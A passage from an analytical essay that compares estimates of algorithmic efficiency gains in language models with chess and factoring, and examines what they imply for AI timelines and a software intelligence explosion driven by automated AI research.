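Here E is the loss that no model can go below, C is training compute, t is the number of years since 2012, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. (The real formula treats the number of parameters and the amount of text separately.) Fitting the formula means choosing the values of E, A, g and α that bring its predicted losses closest to the actual losses of all the models. Setting t to zero and C to a 2023 compute budget then gives the predicted loss for 2012 methods with that much compute.

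That answer depends on α being the same in every year. With a constant α, an improvement saves the same factor of compute in a small run as in a huge one. If old methods gain less from extra compute than new ones, the gap between them widens as budgets grow. Budgets and dates rise together in the data, so the estimate of g can include this widening gap, as if researchers had kept finding new methods.

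The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates shared methods from those of individual companies. The shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over time, while the compute needed for the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61.

### Taking the improvements out again

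Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the estimated gain of about 22,000-fold in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler one. They measured how much more compute the network needed after each change to reach a loss of 5.3.

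| Newer choice | Older or simpler choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each step | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 times |

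These gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, the network needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times they would expect from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a complete Model T.

The largest change was the move to transformers in 2017. Before that, the leading language models were *recurrent networks*, which read a text in order and carry a summary forward, whereas a transformer compares the words of a passage directly with each other. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM, the standard recurrent network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting words, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brings the total reduction in compute to a factor of about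 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing factor appears when the networks get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As training compute C increased, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer but only C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Matching an LSTM trained with compute C therefore takes a transformer compute proportional to about C^0.72, so the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, close to the fourth root in the n^1.5 example. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles this advantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the ratio to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

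The other inventions show no such growth. A transformer built with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

A second gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between larger networks and more text. Influential advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 favoured larger networks. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, found that both should grow in equal proportion. By the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, this correction is worth a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 1.3 × 10^22 typical of notable models in 2023, and 18 at 10^24. These figures assume that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

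At 2023 budgets, the estimates are:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better division between network size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, the whole gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in that time.

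The measured rate of progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Suppose developers keep using one modern design and only raise their budgets. Their efficiency improves by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, even though they have invented nothing new, but it doesn't improve at all against an ordinary transformer, because the modern design is twice as efficient at every budget.

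### Five orders of magnitude

The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, but the 352-fold gain applies to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from an institute that tracks AI trends, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Most of the gain would still come from the same two changes, so the claim that it grows with scale is much safer than the figure of 3,360.

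Poor tuning could also exaggerate the difference. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. A specialist might get better results from a large LSTM, just as Rebel might have done better against Stockfish without its slow adaptor.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case. They counted *mixture-of-experts* networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

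Forethought also calculates how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold improvement comes from the switch to transformers.

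Some gains shrink with scale instead. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. The paper found that filtering helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A small experiment would overestimate the benefit of such a method at scale, just as it underestimates the benefit of the transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as settled and describes an extreme version of it:

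capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, but raising T to 1,000 as well increases it to a million. The paper offers another explanation for the pattern: developers looked for methods that work at large scale because they knew their budgets would grow. If budgets had been fixed, they might have found other methods that helped small runs more.

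This would be adaptation to hardware. Tests of existing networks can't settle how much of the gain it explains, because nobody has the methods that people would have developed without growing budgets. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago describe their earlier survey and small tests. They found that the largest historical advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, but that fits either explanation.

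### Old and new recipes, old and new data

Unlike a factoring program, a neural network learns from data. Estimates based on published models usually count better data as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the measured gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks on which they test their models.

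Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a swap experiment with one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, training networks on the combinations. Loss depends on the text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests instead. With a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

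If these gains multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would need 44 times less compute than the oldest. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold in total. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But in compute the gains seem to overlap, like the gains from the transformer parts that Gundlach and colleagues swapped.

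The experiment's small scale probably favours data. Small networks have little capacity to waste on poor text, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large ones. They also tuned few settings for each recipe. The test questions also suit some collections better than others. Networks trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse on questions about ordinary English prose than those trained on the plain web pages of 2019.

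Patel and Han warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. Many improvements made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test at 10^19 operations can't measure that benefit, just as a speedup can't include the mixed-integer problems that old solvers never finished.

### Six times a year, or sixty

Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher than the earlier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. It estimates what compute alone contributes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members differ in size but share methods and data. It then subtracts that contribution from the overall rise in frontier models' scores. The remainder implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year.

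As with Grace's subtraction for chess, the result depends heavily on how much a doubling of compute seems to add. The estimate is a 4-fold fall each year using LLaMA 2 and a 20-fold fall using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Each family has only four models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly, once some model has reached a capability, others reach it with less compute. MIRI calls this *catch-up* progress. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten widely used tests. For each score, it lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and a weighted average gives a 57-fold fall.

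The slopes in the full post vary widely. At an index score of 45, compute falls 30,000-fold a year, an estimate based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have been trained with huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. Shah accepted that he had been wrong on this point but still considered the method unreliable. The median is the better figure because a single outlying level can't change it much.

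| Estimate | Fixed level | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | from 2012 | 2.5 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, at growing budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests, at 10^19 operations | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
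| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test score | to 2025 | 6 times |
| MIRI | Index score, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times |

The two highest estimates use test scores of finished models, which reflect training after the initial text-prediction stage and may also reflect some tuning to the tests. A small model can also catch up by learning from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, but it could not have existed without BERT. Counting only DistilBERT's own training makes this look like a thirtyfold algorithmic gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to have learned this way, while MIRI's estimate includes them.

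Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It also gives a reason to doubt that figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data and growing budgets could explain part of the difference, but the post leaves open whether they explain enough. A rate of several-fold a year seems well supported for the capabilities of finished models, but the experiments suggest a rate closer to twofold or less for algorithms alone at a fixed budget.

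### Where the likeness to chess and factoring ends

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM follows a power law, as does the gain from better pruning in chess. In the example with branching factors of six and three, the better program needed N^0.613 positions where the old one needed N, and a transformer needs roughly C^0.72 compute where an LSTM needs C. The number field sieve's lead over the quadratic sieve also grows with compute, but not as a simple power.

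Pomerance could work out the form of the number field sieve's running time before a general version existed, but Gundlach and colleagues had to measure their exponents on small networks, and no theory guarantees that the exponents stay the same in large ones. Extrapolation can work in this field. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Curves fitted on small boards predicted how much compute the networks would need on large boards, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more small boards. Jones could check his predictions by training on the large boards. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues hasn't been checked this way, because nobody has yet trained an LSTM with a 2023 compute budget.

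Jones also measured the tradeoff between compute used in training and compute used during play. His programs used AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns by playing against itself and then guides a search for each move. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well using roughly a tenth of the compute for search.

The extra training, like the compute used to develop a chess engine, is worthwhile only if people use the program enough. Most of the chess tests count only the compute used during play, which favours the program with more training. Counting only the training compute has the opposite bias.

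The same exchange now occurs in language models. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of working before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models improved performance about as much as ten times the training compute would have, but each answer takes much more compute to produce. Forethought adds that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. An estimate based on training compute counts the whole improvement as algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from the extra compute used to answer each question.

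The prices of open models give a rough measure of how efficiently models run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on these prices and adjusted for cheaper hardware, that this efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. This is close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain in training, but the match does not confirm either figure, because they measure different costs and a developer can lower one cost by raising the other.

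## What does the evidence imply for forecasts of AI progress?

One way to forecast AI progress is to estimate how much compute a future ability would need with today's algorithms, then estimate when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms will together meet that requirement. This method multiplies hardware growth by the gain from better algorithms, so errors in measuring that gain shift the predicted date.

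### Dates from a steady halving

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" were estimates of the compute required, based on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit, and her median date was around 2050.

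The halving time matters greatly over 20 years. If the computation needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, it falls 256-fold over that period, compared with about 400 million-fold if it halves every 8.4 months, the estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023.

The halving time may also depend on how fast hardware grows. By Forethought's figures, training efficiency doubled about every 7 months while budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a fixed budget. Over ten years, the first rate gives a gain of about 145,000-fold and the second about 600-fold. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to level off should therefore also predict slower algorithmic progress.

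In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to Cotra's starting point. How much compute a task needs depends on the method, and he saw no reason why the first general AI should use compute the way a brain does. He compared Cotra's approach to predicting general AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. He also thought the evidence barely constrained the halving time.

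His objection has a precedent in factoring. Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years also assumed the best method he knew, and better methods soon made it obsolete. But Boudot and colleagues' results for RSA-240 and RSA-250 agree closely with the number field sieve's formula. Such calculations can work well over a short range while the method stays the same, but Cotra's covers decades, during which the method will probably change.

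Christiano, who was mainly interested in how abruptly one AI project could overtake the others, replied to Yudkowsky with his comparison of Fritz and Stockfish 8. A chess project in 1995 with software from 20 years later could have matched the leader with about 50 times less compute. A rival with 50 times the budget could cancel that large advantage. Christiano pointed out that the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue.

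A 50-fold gain in 20 years means the compute required halved about every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed. But the gain depends heavily on the year the project travels back to. Based on Zhukov's match against Fruit, a project that took 15 years of progress back to 2005 would have had a more than 1,100-fold advantage.

The level of performance matters even more. Cotra's method requires an estimate of how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would need for an ability that no program had. The chess equivalent is the compute Fritz would need to play like a modern engine, and possibly no amount is enough. In that case there is no initial requirement for better algorithms to halve. Christiano's figure of 50 is therefore a better answer to worries about a sudden lead than to Yudkowsky's doubts about dates.

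A reader of their exchange illustrated the difficulty with a toy formula:

Elo = ln(ln C) + t

Suppose software adds one unit of strength per unit of time t, while compute grows as e^t and hardware contributes ln t. Hardware's contribution then grows at a rate of 1/t, so hardware adds strength faster than software before t = 1 and more slowly afterwards, even though compute growth and software progress both continue at the same pace. A forecaster who measured the two shares early and assumed they would last would underestimate software's later share. Other problems might behave differently.

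### What could better algorithms do with present machines?

Hippke drew a different forecast from chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*. He inferred that future algorithms would probably use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently, because modern chess engines use old machines about that much more efficiently than older engines did. He was thinking of AI that takes a great deal of compute to build but much less to run.

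Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster performing 10^18 operations per second trains a system, and that running one copy of the system takes 10^14 operations per second. Once training ends, the cluster can run 10,000 copies. If someone then finds a way to run the system with 100 times less compute, the same cluster can run a million.

The inference assumes that AI algorithms have as much room to improve on present machines as chess algorithms had on the machines of the 1990s. Hippke expected the gains in chess to be limited. The gap between old and new engines shrinks on machines as slow as a 386, where no algorithm can do much, and he guessed that the gain on a 100 MHz 486 would never reach 1,000-fold. He also suspected that lack of memory or long waiting times would limit the gain on many other problems, and proposed testing this on speech and image recognition.

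The neural network engine Leela lost strength faster than classical engines as machines slowed down, which weakens the analogy. In the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke suggested that this might be true of neural networks in general. If so, older hardware would suit them less well and the overhang would be smaller. But on a 1990s Pentium, Leela needed only about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8, which is small compared with a factor of 100.

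Memory and chip design are more serious obstacles. A 32-bit processor can't use more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so it can't run a larger model at any speed. Hippke pointed out that advanced AI might depend on a kind of chip that hardly anyone owns yet. Older computers would then be useless for running it, and any rapid expansion would have to wait for factories to make the new chips.

The size of an overhang also doesn't indicate when it will end. By Hippke's first estimate, a 1994 PC running Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level, but nobody wrote that program until 2016.

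### Can research pay for more research?

If copies of an AI system can do AI research, an overhang might become self-reinforcing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up at first, but whether it kept speeding up with a fixed stock of computers would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

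Economists describe this with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which *Estimating Idea Production* applies to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder. The ratio r = λ/β is the *return to research effort*. When effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually doubles r times for every doubling of effort.

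Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Doubling efficiency lets the computers run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about 15 years, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. With λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, the return is slightly below 1 and each doubling takes 6 percent longer than the last. But ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, still take only about 13 times as long as the first.

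### The return to research on Stockfish

Those last two values come from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted the formula to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's distributed testing platform. They estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data can't rule out a value above 1.

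A simpler method is to divide the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 percent) by that of its tests (23 percent), which gives a very different answer of 2.4. This is valid only if both have reached steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a neural network.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also made estimates for other fields, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers. Each of these estimates relies on a single figure for efficiency growth and broad assumptions about the likely values. The range for chess in the table is calculated from the standard error of the chess estimate.

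| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The highest estimate has the weakest basis. It assumes that satisfiability solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, because Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But that conclusion came from a tie in the number of problems solved, which does not measure efficiency. If better software was worth about 24 times the compute over the 21 years in the calculation, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, efficiency doubled only every four and a half years. Dividing the growth rates would then give 1.8 for r instead of 4.2.

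The chess estimate of r depends on the conversion rate of 99 Elo points per doubling of compute. If the true rate is half that, every rating gain represents twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r doubles. Hippke measured about 63 points per doubling for Stockfish 3, which would raise r from 0.825 to about 1.3. Stockfish 14 gained 38 points per doubling in longer games, which would raise r to more than 2. These conversions are rough because nobody has refitted the model with those values, but they put the estimate above the threshold.

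The number of Fishtest tests is also an awkward measure of effort for this purpose. Each test is a batch of games played on volunteers' computers, so more tests mean more development compute as well as more ideas to try. The estimate therefore can't show what more programmers would achieve with the same computers. The number of tests may also rise because an idea looks promising, in which case progress partly causes effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found no good way to correct for this.

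### More researchers, same computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a software-only acceleration would have to do without more of them. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for total research effort F:

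F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour (human or artificial), and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how F changes if both inputs start at 1 with equal weight and compute stays fixed.

| Research labour | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | In between (σ = 1) | Hard substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
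| 100 times as much | 30 times the effort | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2.00 times |

If researchers can easily substitute for computing power, a huge number of them can make up for a shortage of computers by choosing their experiments more carefully. But if substitution is hard, they can at most double the research effort, because they spend their time waiting for results.

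This changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of the effort counts, so r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off such an acceleration.

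To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Under the formula above, the size of this shift implies that σ is about 2.6, so substitution is easy.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean no substitution at all.

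So the same 27 observations support opposite forecasts, and the data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the share changed much. The one-third figure is also in doubt, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

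Researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If runs a thousandth of the size of a frontier training run are informative enough, researchers can do 1,000 times as many on the same computers. A fixed factor like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small runs could keep increasing the number of useful experiments. The history of the transformer suggests this would be difficult, because small tests understate its advantage.

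A bottleneck can also allow a lot of progress before it takes effect. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights, the formula gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32, compared with 2 in the hard case above. Even with this bottleneck, decades of software progress at today's pace could happen within a year or so.

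Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt that historical data can answer the question. According to a summary posted with the article, their estimates for AI laboratories give compute a weight of about two-thirds. If σ is 1, this weight cuts the return to research by a factor of three, to below 1. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to measure the effect of compute directly.

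### Why do software and hardware keep pace?

Indirect evidence also suggests that software depends on hardware. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, noted that algorithms had been about as important as compute in chess, satisfiability and mixed-integer programming. This would be a strange coincidence if software and hardware were unrelated. He suggested three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical ideas that people can adopt quickly, ideas that become useful only on bigger machines, and experiments that use compute to find out which ideas work.

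If hardware stopped improving, the first kind of progress would continue and the other two would slow down. The other two would also explain why software and hardware advance at similar rates.

The older techniques that CPLEX adopted in 1998 are an example of the first kind, the number field sieve of the second, and Stockfish's test games of the third. Many advances draw on more than one of these sources. The number field sieve, for example, also began as theory.

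Gains from software and hardware match only fairly loosely. Counted in doublings, software gained about 73 percent as much as hardware in Koch and colleagues' comparison for linear programming, and 131 percent as much for mixed-integer programming. Just under half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey barely improved while hardware improved rapidly. The pattern also partly reflects which fields people chose to study, so it is weak evidence that hardware determines how fast algorithms improve.

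### Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

AI systems now do some of this research themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, collects the evidence available by September 2026. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. On research benchmarks, the latest models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

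Cunningham and colleagues use this to test whether progress already sustains itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, where one more point takes about 15 percent more effective compute. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. This gives a return to research of 1, meaning that 15 percent more effort eventually yields 15 percent more efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point improvement must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

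The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, but they expect the figure to rise as models improve.

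Their threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The next table repeats their calculation with other rates they cite. It uses natural-log units, in which small values are close to percentages, so 0.15 corresponds to their 15 percent.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
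| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

The reported gain of 0.09 is below the threshold in the first three rows but sufficient in the last. The small-scale rate may be the most relevant if training budgets stop growing, and it gives by far the highest threshold. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, given how much more compute OpenAI spends on coding models, which would lower the return and raise the threshold further.

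In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli divides the problem differently. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and also become cheaper to run. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still require people limit progress, and if it only becomes more capable, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates only if the return on each is above 1.

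Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do, which gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about as fast as research staff has grown.

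He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published studies, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could still prevent an acceleration even when both returns exceed 1.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than all the other inputs combined. Both conditions hold in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Equal-performance comparisons measure this rate, so disagreements over them directly affect the forecast.

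### Is chess a fair model for AI research?

Tadepalli lists the Stockfish estimate beside several for neural networks, all of which are higher. People have long disputed whether chess belongs in that comparison. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that problems range from those where nearly all progress comes from software to those where nearly all comes from hardware. Drawing conclusions about AI from chess requires a reason to think the two are close together on that range.

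Critics of Grace's survey raised a related objection. They said that in fields such as factoring and satisfiability, hundreds of specialists refine solutions to narrow problems, whereas progress towards general AI depends more on a few people who find a simple new design. One critic suggested studying younger fields instead, and asking researchers how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them.

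Christiano replied that machine learning also advances by slowly accumulating small tricks. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, satisfiability, image classification and factoring more than a problem like multiplication. He would take it as evidence about neural networks if doubling the research effort doubled performance in several such fields, and would be more sceptical if it rarely did.

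Gundlach and colleagues found that just two changes produced most of the gain they measured, which gives the critics some support. But the gains from both changes grow with scale, as some gains in chess and factoring do, so an important feature of neural networks had already appeared in the older fields.

Chess and AI research differ more clearly in how easily ideas can be tested. Stockfish's developers can try a change in thousands of half-minute games and get an unambiguous score. Some AI research is as easy to test, such as making a program run faster on a given chip, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate easily checked work first. But the gains from such work can be limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only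 about half.

Chess is probably a better guide to that kind of work than to the search for a successor to the transformer, where a convincing test may need a large training run. Christiano compared many fields, but so far this hasn't narrowed the range of estimates much. The central estimates of r run from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for satisfiability, and most of the ranges around them include the threshold of 1.
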